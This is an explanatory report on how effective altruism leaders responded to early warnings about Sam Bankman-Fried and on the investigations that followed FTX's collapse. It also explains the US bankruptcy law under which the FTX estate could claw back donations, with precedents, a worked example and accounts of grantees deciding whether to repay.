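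People also disagree about what caused the split. Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite* describes a dispute over whether to tell investors about roughly $4 million that Alameda had misplaced. One of those who left later checked the agenda for the April meeting and found no mention of it. The staff evidently left for several reasons, including, for at least some of them, Bankman-Fried's dishonesty.

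### Who heard the complaints

Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) was an early report that the complaints had reached the movement's institutions. A person with knowledge of the discussions told Semafor that the trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism had considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and taken no action. Bankman-Fried was on the board of the centre's US arm until 2019.

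Four people with knowledge of the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. In an email that TIME saw, someone wrote that MacAskill had dismissed their worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor". Most of TIME's sources were anonymous, but its reporters also had documents from the period. None of those who gave warnings said they had reported specific crimes or foreseen a fraud on this scale.

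MacAskill gave his account in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024). He had heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management and bad at handling conflict, and that he preferred doubling down to accepting a lower return. MacAskill gave several reasons for later discounting this:

- The investor most involved in the dispute kept some money in Alameda and saw no need to remove Bankman-Fried from the centre's board.
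- The people who left had expected Alameda to fail, but it and FTX became enormously successful.
- Some former critics later traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund or became regrantors.

Several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment checked a similar draft of this account and told MacAskill it was accurate. One former employee wrote in 2023 that saying anything harsher about Bankman-Fried before the collapse would have meant refusing to learn from a failed prediction.

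These reasons explain why people changed their minds about Bankman-Fried's ability, but are much weaker evidence that he was honest. A business can make money for years while its founder misleads people. One commenter pointed out that former critics had a financial reason to be on good terms with FTX, so their return did not show that they had been wrong about his character.

MacAskill's account also conflicts with TIME's. He says he heard about the dispute only afterward, but TIME dates some of the warnings to the weeks before the April meeting. The complaints he lists do not include dishonesty or relationships with subordinates, although TIME's sources said Mac Aulay had raised both. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024) sets out these differences and notes that MacAskill had not denied hearing ethical complaints.

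Bouscal told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. MacAskill remembered a heated conversation about something else, and said Mac Aulay did not think he had meant to intimidate her.

A few people had newer concerns. One commenter on MacAskill's reflections had estimated in November 2021 that FTX customers had a 10 percent chance of losing money in any given year. They also knew of warnings that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, partly to support the price of its own tokens, and of advice against putting FTX's name on the Future Fund. They passed all this on to someone who later remembered little of it. The commenter expected losses to come from hacks or bad investments rather than fraud, and lowered the estimate to 5 percent in March 2022. They lost some savings when FTX failed.

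### What people could have known

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of knowledge as one:

| What someone might have known | Evidence before November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried was a poor or dishonest manager | First-hand complaints from 2018, which reached several leaders of the movement |
| His companies were badly governed | Alameda's poor records in 2018, and later FTX's lack of a working board, a risk department and a chief financial officer |
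| FTX was taking customers' money | No evidence that anyone knew except Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Wang and Singh |

FTX did not open until 2019, so the people who left Alameda in April 2018 could not have known what it would do with deposits. But their complaints went beyond bad management to include lying to investors, which can itself be fraud. Someone who took the planning document at face value would have had good reason to be careful with any company Bankman-Fried ran.

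FTX's governance was probably the easiest of the three to check. MacAskill now thinks that knowing how badly the company was run would have helped much more than a better way of collecting opinions about its founder. Anyone considering a senior post at the foundation could have asked who sat on FTX's board. It is not publicly known whether Beckstead asked, and he declined to answer TIME's detailed questions.

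The Centre for Effective Altruism also had an earlier warning about cryptocurrency donors, when US prosecutors charged its donor Ben Delo, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, with failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. The centre then announced a policy of checking its donors and, according to Semafor, hired an outside firm to research those who gave more than $20,000 a year. Bankman-Fried's companies and foundation gave far more than that in 2022, but the centre has not published what its checks on him found.

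### The investigation for Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz soon after FTX collapsed to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Zach Robinson, chief executive of the US charity, announced in *EV updates: FTX settlement and the future of EV* (Robinson, 2023) that Mintz had found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee knew of the fraud.

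Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent 11 years as a prosecutor in the office that prosecuted Bankman-Fried. Halperin (2023) confirmed Robinson's summary and noted that it fitted the evidence at the trial, where Ellison, Wang and Singh testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known. Their testimony carries some weight because all three had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with prosecutors, so they had a reason to name anyone else involved.

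But the finding covers only whether people at Effective Ventures knew of the crime, not whether they ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty or checked his business properly. It also does not cover Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Effective Ventures published no further details, saying it wanted to protect witnesses' confidentiality and its own legal privileges.

In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024), Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the US charity's board in 2023, described the investigation as narrow and mainly about the charity's legal exposure. Its scope may have been a little wider, but outsiders can't tell without the report.

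The investigation also delayed some public accounts. MacAskill had a blog post ready in March 2023, but Mintz objected that it could influence other witnesses. He recalled the firm saying that publishing the draft would come close to making it consider resigning. The concern about witnesses was reasonable for an investigator, but the objection helped keep one of the people who knew most from explaining himself publicly until April 2024, 17 months after the collapse.

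### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into the UK half of Effective Ventures on 19 December 2022, a month after the charity reported FTX's bankruptcy to the commission. The inquiry examined whether the trustees had protected its money and how they had governed the charity, including how they handled conflicts of interest with funders. The commission used its legal powers several times to obtain documents from the trustees and others.

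According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the trustees acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 they held from FTX. They also obtained a legal defense from the National Crime Agency. This defense protects people from prosecution for handling suspicious money if they report it.

The commission was more critical of how the charity had operated before the collapse. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The report does not name them, but the posts match those of Beckstead and MacAskill. It was not always clear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the foundation. The charity gave trustees no formal training on conflicts of interest, and it did not require new trustees to disclose conflicts until October 2022. It did not consistently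 follow its financial rules or regularly review them as its income grew.

Even so, the commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Both trustees with FTX connections resigned during the inquiry.

The report clears the trustees of misconduct in a fairly narrow area. It does not discuss the 2018 complaints or whether the trustees should have trusted Bankman-Fried in the first place. The UK charity also received only a small part of the money. It later repaid $4.2 million, about 16 percent of the $26.8 million that the UK and US charities together received from FTX in 2022. The rest had gone to the US charity, which the inquiry did not cover.

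### Calls for a wider investigation

Kagan wanted an outside investigation, with published results, into the mistakes people in effective altruism had made in their relationship with FTX. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then shown no interest in reform. In *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (Bensinger, 2024), the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger asked why nobody had paid even one person to establish what happened. He thought a clear account would help keep people from accepting more blame than they deserved.

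Bensinger also passed on an explanation from someone involved in the movement's early response, who said that leaders had been overworked, that old promises of confidentiality would get in the way, and that a court might force investigators to hand over what witnesses told them. Many leaders also thought they already knew what had happened and did not find it very interesting. The same person said that protecting reputations had little to do with it, which Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, did not believe.

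Some people thought a wider investigation would not achieve much. A commenter under Kagan's post drew an analogy to a bank that relies on its executives hearing rumors of theft. If money went missing, the bank would need better controls, and studying how the rumors spread would not provide them. The commenter also cited research suggesting that character is a poor predictor of white-collar crime.

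Habryka agreed that rumors were a poor defense, but saw this as a reason to investigate. He thought the movement's leaders still relied on rumors, and that a detailed case study would show people why they needed something better. Another commenter objected to the word "rumor", because Alameda's former staff had reported dishonesty they had seen themselves.

Habryka has the better argument. The movement could adopt financial controls without an investigation, but controls on donors would not reveal whether a leader had heard credible complaints and decided the money was worth the risk, which people choosing future leaders would want to know.

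Robinson acknowledged in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that Effective Ventures had made mistakes that hurt the community, and said its management had not kept up with its growth. In mid-2022, for example, the organization had about a dozen projects and only one in-house lawyer. Robinson also said it had no plans for further investigations. The philosopher Leif Wenar was much harsher in a magazine essay (Wenar, 2024), arguing that effective altruism's founders had always struggled to escape accountability, while Bankman-Fried was now facing it.

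### Investors, auditors and regulators

People who defend the movement's leaders often point out that professionals missed the fraud too. Sequoia and BlackRock had invested in FTX, and auditors had approved its accounts. In March 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 1.3 percent chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. Commenters on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) argued it was unfair to expect charity advisers to do better than traders who could have made a fortune by spotting the problem.

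FTX also tried to mislead professionals. The ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management* says the bankruptcy examiner reported that Fenwick & West, FTX's outside law firm, had been "directly involved" in efforts to hide FTX's close relationship with Alameda from regulators and investors. The firm stands by its work.

This is a good defense against the charge that charity leaders should have discovered the theft. They had no access to FTX's bank accounts, and the four people who knew were lying about them. But the investors' trust was weaker evidence of honesty than it looked, because an investor can expect to profit from investing in a company that might be fraudulent. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 25 percent chance of being a fraud and becoming worthless, and will otherwise double in value. A $100 investment is then worth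 $150 on average, so the investor might reasonably buy shares without spending much time looking for fraud, especially if others are competing for the deal.

A charity has more to lose from a donor's fraud than from the failure of an honest donor's business. In both cases it loses future income, but after a fraud it may also have to repay money it has already spent and defend its reputation.

The audits provided limited assurance too. As one commenter under Kagan's post noted, FTX's auditors gave no opinion on its internal controls for 2021 and said so in their reports. FTX's regulator in the Bahamas apparently did not insist on one. A competent accountant with access to the company might have quickly noticed that it was mixing customers' money with its own. Charities were unlikely to get that access, but they could have asked for independent assurance before relying on tens of millions of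 dollars. MacAskill has since concluded that people should not count on venture capitalists or the financial press to detect fraud.

The professionals' failure is a much weaker defense for the praise some leaders gave Bankman-Fried. MacAskill knew him personally and had heard from people who had worked with him, whereas most of FTX's customers knew only his public image. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible investor. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" MacAskill later said that he had only wanted the two to talk, and that he was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his fortune.

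MacAskill had also praised Bankman-Fried publicly for being vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla. Bankman-Fried was then sharing a $30 million penthouse with nine other people. MacAskill had asked Singh about the penthouse, and Singh told him that FTX had few other suitable places to house staff in the Bahamas. MacAskill says he believed what he told people about Bankman-Fried, and now hates that he helped improve Bankman-Fried's reputation.

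Even without proof of fraud, leaders had enough reason to be more careful about what they said. Keeping more distance from Bankman-Fried probably would not have stopped him from taking deposits, but it could have protected their own organizations from some of the damage. FTX also benefited from the connection. One of its advertisements showed him beside a statement that he was in cryptocurrency to have the greatest "global impact for good".

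### Staking everything on favorable odds

Some critics think effective altruism contributed to the fraud more directly, through Bankman-Fried's ideas about risk. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. With some caveats about the hypothetical, Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly.

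He was applying expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. Suppose a donor starts with $1 million and bets all of it each time at those odds. The first bet is worth 0.51 × $2 million, or $1.02 million on average, so someone who cares only about the average accepts it, and accepts every later bet for the same reason. After *n* bets, the donor has a 0.51ⁿ chance of holding 2ⁿ million dollars and otherwise has nothing, which makes the average 1.02ⁿ million dollars.

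| Bets | Chance of having any money left | Money after winning every bet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | $2 million | $1.02 million |
| 5 | 3.5% | $32 million | $1.10 million |
| 10 | 0.12% | $1.02 billion | $1.22 million |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | $1.05 trillion | $1.49 million |

As the bets continue, the average outcome keeps rising, but it depends increasingly on a tiny chance of a vast fortune, and the donor becomes almost certain to lose everything. Better odds only delay that loss: a donor with a 90 percent chance of winning each bet has only about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving 50 of them.

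Betting only a small fraction of the total each time avoids the problem. With a 51 percent chance of winning, staking 2 percent of the current total gives the fastest long-run growth. A donor who wins 510 of 1,000 such bets finishes about 22 percent richer, and no losing streak can reduce the total to zero.

Most people would also refuse the original bet because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Each extra dollar also does less good for donors, who usually fund the best projects first. If the good they do grows with the square root of their money, for example, doubling their money does only 41 percent more good. A 51 percent chance of doing 1.41 times as much good is worth about 0.72 times what they can already achieve, so they should refuse. One commenter on Bensinger's post noted that Bankman-Fried thought the value of donations did not diminish in this way, a view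 most people in effective altruism did not accept.

The theory fits some of what he did. Former Alameda staff had complained in 2018 that he wanted to double down, and in 2022 he used customers' deposits to keep Alameda going. Ellison testified at his trial that Bankman-Fried had rejected rules against lying and stealing and thought the only rule that mattered was to maximize the total good. Her testimony is fairly strong evidence about his beliefs, though she was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a shorter sentence.

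It is weaker evidence that those beliefs caused the fraud. Many people steal to save a failing business without any theory of ethics. FTX had also been sending customers' money to Alameda since 2019, and careless or dishonest bookkeeping might explain that just as well as a deliberate gamble. Bankman-Fried was also betting with other people's money. An honest calculation would have counted their losses and the harm to every cause he supported, so the bet may have been bad even by his own standard.

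Mainstream writing in effective altruism rejected the idea that good ends justify harmful means before FTX failed. 80,000 Hours had long advised readers against taking harmful jobs in order to do good. In September 2022, Karnofsky warned that trying to maximize any single idea of the good was dangerous. In his November 2022 statement, MacAskill wrote that wanting to improve the world "in no way justifies fraud". He argues that even a strict utilitarian, who judges actions only by their effect on well-being, has strong reasons to be honest, and that people should not be certain enough of utilitarianism to break ordinary moral rules.

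Critics reply that the warnings were too quiet. Bankman-Fried talked openly about his appetite for risk while 80,000 Hours and others presented him as a model of earning to give, and few people in the movement challenged him in public. MacAskill partly agrees. He says he treated the confusion between effective altruism and crude utilitarianism as a misunderstanding to correct afterward, when he should have made respect for ordinary morality central to how he explained the movement.

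## How bankruptcy law lets creditors take back donations

US bankruptcy law can require people who received donations from FTX to return them, even if they knew nothing about the fraud and have already spent the money. The law allows this because FTX's creditors would otherwise pay for gifts they never agreed to.

The Bankruptcy Code (Title 11 of the U.S. Code) lets a trustee undo, or "avoid", certain payments that a company made before its bankruptcy and collect the money for its creditors. FTX's Chapter 11 case had no trustee. In such cases the company itself has these powers, so FTX's new managers could use them.

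FTX could sue people to recover money it had chosen to give them. Richard Posner (1995) explained why such suits are possible in *Scholes v. Lehmann*, a federal appeals court decision. Michael Douglas had raised $30 million by promising investors returns of 10 to 20 percent a month from trading commodities, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. His companies also gave money to five religious organizations. Posner held that the companies were legally separate from Douglas and that he had harmed them by giving away their money. Once a court-appointed receiver had replaced him, the companies could recover the donations, because the money would go to the investors he had cheated and not to him.

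### Preferences

Suppose a company has $100 left and owes two lenders $100 each. If it pays one of them in full a week before filing for bankruptcy, the other gets nothing. Lawyers call this payment a preference. Undoing it lets the two lenders share the money and gives creditors less reason to rush to strip a failing company of its assets.

Under Section 547 of the U.S. Code's bankruptcy title (2024), a payment is a preference if an insolvent company used it to pay an existing debt and the creditor got more than it would have in a liquidation. The company must normally have made the payment within 90 days before the bankruptcy petition, which for FTX means on or after 13 August 2022. The period is a year for payments to insiders, such as directors and their relatives. The law presumes that the company was insolvent during the 90 days before the petition, and a preference claim doesn't require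 proof of dishonesty.

Creditors can keep a payment made in the ordinary course of business, or one for which they gave something of equal value at about the same time. When FTX filed for bankruptcy, a creditor could also keep payments from a company if they totaled less than $7,575.

Most donations are not preferences, because the donor owes the charity nothing. But a binding promise could create a debt, and Posner noted that courts often enforce pledges to charity. A grantee who received an installment under a signed agreement in September 2022 might therefore count as a creditor collecting an old debt. For most gifts, though, the estate has a stronger claim under the law of fraudulent transfers.

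### Fraudulent transfers

The term "fraudulent transfer" is misleading because the recipient, and sometimes the payer, may have done nothing wrong. Section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code covers payments made within two years before the bankruptcy petition was filed. For FTX, that period began on 11 November 2020, so it includes every payment the Future Fund made.

The section has two main tests. A transfer is actually fraudulent if the company made it "with actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. It is constructively fraudulent, whatever the company intended, if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was either insolvent, short of capital for its business, or expecting debts it could not pay on time.

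Constructive fraud is usually easier to prove against a charity, because a donor plainly receives less than it gives. The remaining argument is about the donor's finances. If a court believed Bankman-Fried's claim that FTX was solvent, that would weaken the estate's case but not necessarily defeat it. A company whose assets exceed its debts on paper can still have too little capital to operate, and FTX had promised customers that they could withdraw their deposits at any time.

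Proving actual fraud requires evidence of what the people in charge intended. Courts often infer intent to defraud from a Ponzi scheme, since anyone running one knows that the last investors will lose their money. But FTX also had a real business that earned trading fees, so the inference is less automatic. The guilty pleas of Ellison, Wang and Singh would help the estate, just as Douglas's plea agreement, on which Posner relied heavily, helped in that case. Even if Bankman-Fried sincerely wanted to reduce the risks of AI, he could still have intended to defraud if he knew he was giving away money owed to customers.

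The estate has to prove its case. In 2012 the American Cancer Society defeated a receiver's claim on appeal because he had no hard evidence that the donations it received were fraudulent transfers. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2012), the court held that an SEC complaint was not evidence of the charges it contained. The court therefore did not have to consider whether the charity had acted in good faith.

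### State law and the deadline for suing

For older gifts, the estate can use Section 544 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it bring any claim that one of the company's unsecured creditors could have brought under state law. Most states have similar rules on fraudulent transfers but allow more time, often four years. The longer period made little difference to Future Fund grantees, but it could expose organizations that had taken money from Bankman-Fried's companies earlier.

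The estate also has a limited time to sue, normally two years after the court's "order for relief" under Section 546 of the U.S. Code's bankruptcy title, with a possible extension if a trustee takes over. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* explains that in a voluntary bankruptcy the order takes effect on the day of filing. FTX's deadline was therefore 11 November 2024, except where a recipient agreed to extend it. A grantee who heard nothing in the first year could still be sued in the second.

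### Why good faith and spending the money are weak defenses

Section 548 protects people who took a payment in good faith, but only up to the value they gave the company in return. If a company pays an honest builder $50,000 for an office roof worth that much, the builder can keep the money even if the company's owner was trying to cheat creditors, because the creditors now have a claim on an office with a better roof. A charity may have acted in equally good faith, but it has given the company nothing that creditors can use.

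A charity probably could not keep a donation by arguing that the donor got good publicity in return, judging by Posner's reasoning about one of Douglas's investors. The investor, Joseph Phillips, had made almost $300,000 and argued that his investments had kept the companies going for longer. Posner answered that the longer a Ponzi scheme lasts, the more its investors lose. Publicity that brought FTX more customers would have done the same kind of harm.

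The religious organizations had spent all the money Douglas gave them on missionary work, earthquake relief in San Francisco, a chicken hatchery in Africa and other things. They argued that a court could order them to return the original money but not to pay an equal sum from other funds. Posner rejected this argument because it would give recipients of suspicious gifts a reason to spend them as fast as possible. The court upheld judgments totaling $509,000 against the organizations.

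At the hearing, someone worried, half jokingly, that charities would have to hold annual "fraud balls" to raise money for such judgments. Posner considered whether charities could protect themselves by checking their donors, which he thought hardly feasible, or by keeping cash in reserve or buying insurance. But the statute made no exception for charities, and he thought it was up to legislators to create one.

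*Scholes* applied an old Illinois statute, but Posner noted that the statute that replaced it had almost the same wording on equivalent value as the Bankruptcy Code. Courts still rely on the decision. A Virginia bankruptcy court quoted it in November 2023 in a trustee's suit against a Methodist church in Alabama, according to Go Syfert's *Scholes v. Lehmann* page, which tracks later citations.

### People paid by the first recipient

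After undoing a transfer, the estate still has to collect the money, a separate step covered by Section 550, which FindLaw reproduces. The estate can collect from the first recipient, from anyone for whose benefit the company made the payment, and from later recipients. It can recover the full amount only once, however many people it sues.

Later recipients have a defense that the first recipient lacks. They can keep the money if they took it for value, in good faith and without knowing that the original transfer could be undone. Anyone who then receives the money from them in good faith can keep it too. In *Memorandum of Decision*, a trustee tried to recover a fraudulent transfer from a company called Salem, and Judge James Haines ruled for Salem on these grounds.

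The first recipient must have given value to the bankrupt company, but Section 550 does not say that value from a later recipient must go to the company. A researcher who works for a charity has given the charity her labor, and it does not matter that FTX got nothing from her. If the charity gave her money to support her studies, her defense is much weaker, because the money was a gift both to the charity and to her.

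Many AI safety grants fall somewhere between a wage and a gift. A contract to write a report for $20,000 looks like an exchange, while a $20,000 grant for three months of independent study, with no obligation to produce anything, looks more like a gift, even if the recipient works very hard. The way a charity worded its agreements could therefore matter a good deal.

Fiscal sponsors complicate this. If a sponsor only held the money for a researcher's project and had no real choice over its use, the estate could argue that the researcher was the first recipient, or that FTX had made the payment for her benefit. In either case, the defense for later recipients would not apply to her. She would have a better argument for that defense if the sponsor chose its own projects.

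### The 1998 protection for charitable gifts

Three years after *Scholes*, Congress created an exception for charities in the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*. Trustees had been suing churches to recover donations from members who later went bankrupt. The Act protects a gift from a claim of constructive fraud if it is no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross annual income, or if it is larger but fits the donor's usual pattern of giving. It also blocks state-law claims to recover the same gift.

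For example, someone who earns $80,000 a year and gives $8,000 to her church has given 10 percent of her income. If she goes bankrupt the next year, the church can keep the money even though she was already insolvent when she gave it, unless she made the gift to cheat her creditors.

The exception covers only gifts from a "natural person", meaning a human being, and not those from companies like FTX or Alameda. The recipient must also be a qualifying charity or public body, so gifts to individual researchers don't qualify. The exception doesn't protect against a claim of actual fraud either, so a court could have undone any grants Bankman-Fried made with intent to defraud, even if he had made them from his personal bank account.

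### A worked example

Suppose an insolvent company gives a charity $1 million in June 2022 and files for bankruptcy on 11 November. By then the charity has spent $900,000, of which $200,000 went to a researcher, and has $100,000 left. Nobody at the charity knew of any fraud, and the company had made no binding promise before it paid.

| Claim | Against the charity | Against the researcher |
|---|---|---|
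| Preference | Nothing: the gift paid no debt, and June is outside the 90 days | Nothing |
| Constructive fraud | Up to $1 million | Nothing if she earned the money in good faith; up to $200,000 if it was a gift |
| Actual fraud | Up to $1 million, if the company intended to cheat creditors | The same as for constructive fraud |
| State law | Usually up to $1 million, but the estate hardly needs it for such a recent gift | Usually the same as above |

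The charity is liable for ten times what it has left of the gift. To pay in full, it would need $900,000 from its reserves or from other donors, who presumably gave for some other purpose. If the charity has no other money, the estate might get $100,000 and have to decide whether suing the researcher is worthwhile.

If her $200,000 was a gift, the estate could recover it from her and the rest from the charity, but no more than $1 million altogether. If it was pay for honest work, she can keep it, and the charity remains liable for the whole $1 million. The charity's staff and landlord can also keep the other $700,000, because they gave labor and office space in return.

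Timing could change the result. If the charity had paid the researcher in late November, when FTX's collapse was front-page news, she would have had trouble claiming she did not know the money was at risk. If the company had made the gift in September under a binding promise, the estate could add a preference claim.

The donor's identity matters even more. If an individual with an income of $10 million had given the same $1 million, the gift would have been 10 percent of her income and the constructive-fraud claim would fail. The estate would then have to prove that she intended to defraud her creditors.

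### Petters and Madoff

The closest precedent for charities is the case of Tom Petters, a Minnesota businessman whose $3.7 billion Ponzi scheme collapsed in 2008. Douglas Kelley, the lawyer recovering the money, adjusted his demands to what each charity could afford. He told the Star Tribune in *College of St. Benedict gets reprieve on return of $2 million* that some large charities could repay everything, while others had spent the money and could repay only part. "Some were so small I just let them go," he said. Kelley's decision was a practical one and gave small charities no legal right to keep the money. But lawsuits are expensive, so any estate has a similar reason not to pursue a student over a few thousand dollars.

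In April 2012, while Kelley was still suing charities, Minnesota changed its law to protect them. According to *Legislative Protection for Charities Caught by Ponzi Clawbacks* (Phelps, 2012), the new law cut the period for recovering donations from six years to two and applied to lawsuits already under way. It also adopted the 15 percent rule from the federal exception, apparently without limiting it to individual donors.

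The College of St. Benedict benefited almost at once. It had received $2 million from Petters's family foundation toward a $3 million pledge and had named an auditorium after his parents. Kelley sued for the $2 million under a federal debt-collection law, but a judge dismissed the case because only the US government could use that law. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted that the new Minnesota law had already blocked the more promising legal route. The college nevertheless settled later, according to Twin Cities Business's *St. Ben's Settles Petters Clawback; Legal Costs Mounting*.

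Other charities found that the new law did not cover them. Frank Vennes, a business associate of Petters, had given a $2 million promissory note to the foundation of a Christian college, now the University of Northwestern in St. Paul. The note was a Petters company's written promise to pay, and it earned 60 percent interest a year. After two years, the company paid the foundation $5.12 million. In 2015 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota considered whether the payment was a protected "contribution". Kelley argued that it was not, because Vennes had made the gift and Petters's company was only paying a debt. The court let Kelley continue his claims against this foundation and two others, according to Nonprofit Issues's *Ponzi scheme trustee may pursue charities*.

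The court had only refused to dismiss the case, although Christianity Today described the decision as an order to return about $5 million. The magazine also reported that Northwestern had already given the money to other charities. If Northwestern lost, it would have to sue them or raise its students' tuition. The charity in the example above is in the same position, except that it passed a share of the money to a researcher rather than to other nonprofits.

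The case of Bernard Madoff, whose investment firm collapsed in the same year, is less directly relevant because most of the disputes were with investors. A customer who had deposited $1 million with Madoff and withdrawn $1.5 million could usually keep the first $1 million, since the firm had owed it to her, but the remaining $500,000 was other customers' money. A charity that receives a gift has made no deposit, so its whole gift is at risk.

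The Madoff cases also show why proof of intent matters. Section 546 protects many payments by stockbrokers from claims of constructive fraud, so the trustee had to rely mainly on claims of actual fraud, which covered only the two years before the bankruptcy. In 2019 a New York bankruptcy court allowed him to undo more than $3 million in transfers on that basis, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 550* case summaries. This protection covers trading in securities and similar contracts, so it would not help the recipient of an ordinary research grant.

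### Should charities get more protection?

The Minnesota bankruptcy court described the dispute as "a snarl of conflicting public policy considerations". Charities do not take donations for profit, and they have usually spent the money on their work by the time a trustee contacts them. If they repay it with new donations, they could lose those donors. But the fraudster stole the money from other people, and he may give generously because donations make his business look successful and trustworthy, an effect the court called a "luster factor".

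Habryka, whose organization Lightcone was fighting a claim from the FTX estate, called the law "kind of broken" for nonprofits. He wanted Congress to extend the 1998 exception to donations from companies and foundations. Another commenter objected that charities had at least got some good out of the money, while FTX's victims "got $0". The commenter also pointed out that the change would not help with a donor like Bankman-Fried, because the exception does not apply to gifts made with intent to defraud.

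It would also be hard to choose a suitable limit for companies. An individual who gives away 15 percent of her gross income will usually notice the loss, but the same limit would let a supermarket chain with a profit margin of 2 percent give away far more than its profits. Even a company that was losing money could give away $150 million a year if its gross income was $1 billion. That is almost as much as the Future Fund promised in total. Shortening the two-year period would not have helped Future Fund grantees much either, unless legislators cut it to a few months. Such a short period would encourage owners of failing companies to give their money to favorite causes before creditors could reach it.

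Repaying a donation can still harm a charity much more than it helps any one creditor. FTX owed its customers $8.7 billion, so recovering $1 million would add about one cent for every $87 they were owed. Repaying that sum might close a small charity. But every recipient could make this argument, and creditors would lose more if all of them kept their money. The Future Fund had apparently paid out roughly $90 million, about 1 percent of what customers were owed.

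A narrower reform could protect money that a charity had spent normally before it had any reason for suspicion, and require the charity to return the rest. In the worked example, the charity would owe $100,000 instead of $1 million. Excluding unusual spending from the protection would make Posner's worry about recipients rushing to spend less serious, though courts would have to decide what counted as unusual. The user who replied to Habryka suggested instead that strong protection for large gifts might depend on whether the company had an acceptable, comprehensive audit. This would give charities a reason to ask for an audit before relying on the money.

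Posner thought legislators could also let courts weigh the hardship on each side. That would be fairer in individual cases but harder to predict, and a small charity might have to pay for a long lawsuit to find out whether it qualified.

Not all legislators have moved in the charities' favor. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that some states were reconsidering whether to be lenient toward charities. The federal charitable exception in Section 548 is still limited to gifts from natural persons, according to a copy that CustomsMobile last checked on 11 November 2026.

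## Returning the money: voluntary repayment, lawsuits and settlements

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) decided to give up its FTX grant within weeks of the bankruptcy, before anyone knew whether the law would require it. Lightcone had spent nearly all of its FTX money by then, and the estate later sued it and several related organizations for almost $5 million. Most grantees were somewhere between these two positions and had to work out how much they owed and how much they could afford to repay.

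### Did grantees owe the money back?

ARC had received $1.25 million. It said in *Funding from FTX* that it now believed the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it intended to return all of it. It did not expect to know how to do this responsibly for some time, because much depended on the bankruptcy, and it would set the money aside until then.

ARC allowed itself to reconsider only if customers and creditors unexpectedly got all their money back. This exception makes sense if the purpose of returning the money is to make up for customers' losses, since they would have none left. It makes less sense to someone who objects to benefiting from theft at all, because later repayment would not change how FTX got the money.

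ARC called its own decision particularly straightforward because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to replace the money. It thought the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants, especially if they had spent them on projects they would not have started without FTX and were less likely to raise more.

A commenter on the Aceso Under Glass post about FTX money argued that a person who has spent her grant has a better excuse for not repaying it than a charity does. She gave up time she could have sold to someone else, so repaying her wages would leave her worse off than if she had never heard of FTX. A cancer charity that spends a fraudster's $500,000 on cancer research has made no such sacrifice, because funding such research is its only purpose. The commenter conceded that the charity might have lowered its standards a little to spend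 the extra money, in which case repaying all of it would leave it slightly worse off.

For charities that the Future Fund had encouraged to expand, the difference might be more than slight. Suppose a charity spent $500,000 from FTX on an extra project that did half as much good per dollar as its usual work. If it cuts its usual work to repay the money, it loses twice as much good as the grant achieved. If it had spent the grant on its usual work and saved its own money, repayment would leave it about where it started. ARC was therefore right to single out projects that would not have existed without FTX.

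FTX's customers lost the same amount however the charity spent the money. The charity's hardship seems a good reason to ask for less or allow more time, but a weaker reason to let it keep everything, particularly if it has reserves or donors willing to help.

The blogger behind Aceso Under Glass had spent all but a fifth of her $33,000 grant by November 2022. Her regrantor had already allowed her to put the remainder toward any reasonable project, so she could have earned it by doing more work. She chose not to because FTX's executives had apparently stolen partly to get such projects done, and doing more of them would reward the theft. She thought a prosperous economy depends on people trusting that thieves won't get what they want, even if they want something good.

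She did not try to repay the other four-fifths, and she defined spent money broadly. She counted taxes not yet paid on a grant, and the cost of returning home for an acquaintance who had quit a job and moved abroad because of FTX funding.

The blogger tried for months to return the money, emailing the estate at an address meant for voluntary repayments, but got no answer. If the estate still didn't reply, she planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity. She chose it because FTX had shown little interest in American poverty and she knew nobody at the charity, so the donation would benefit neither FTX's goals nor her friends.

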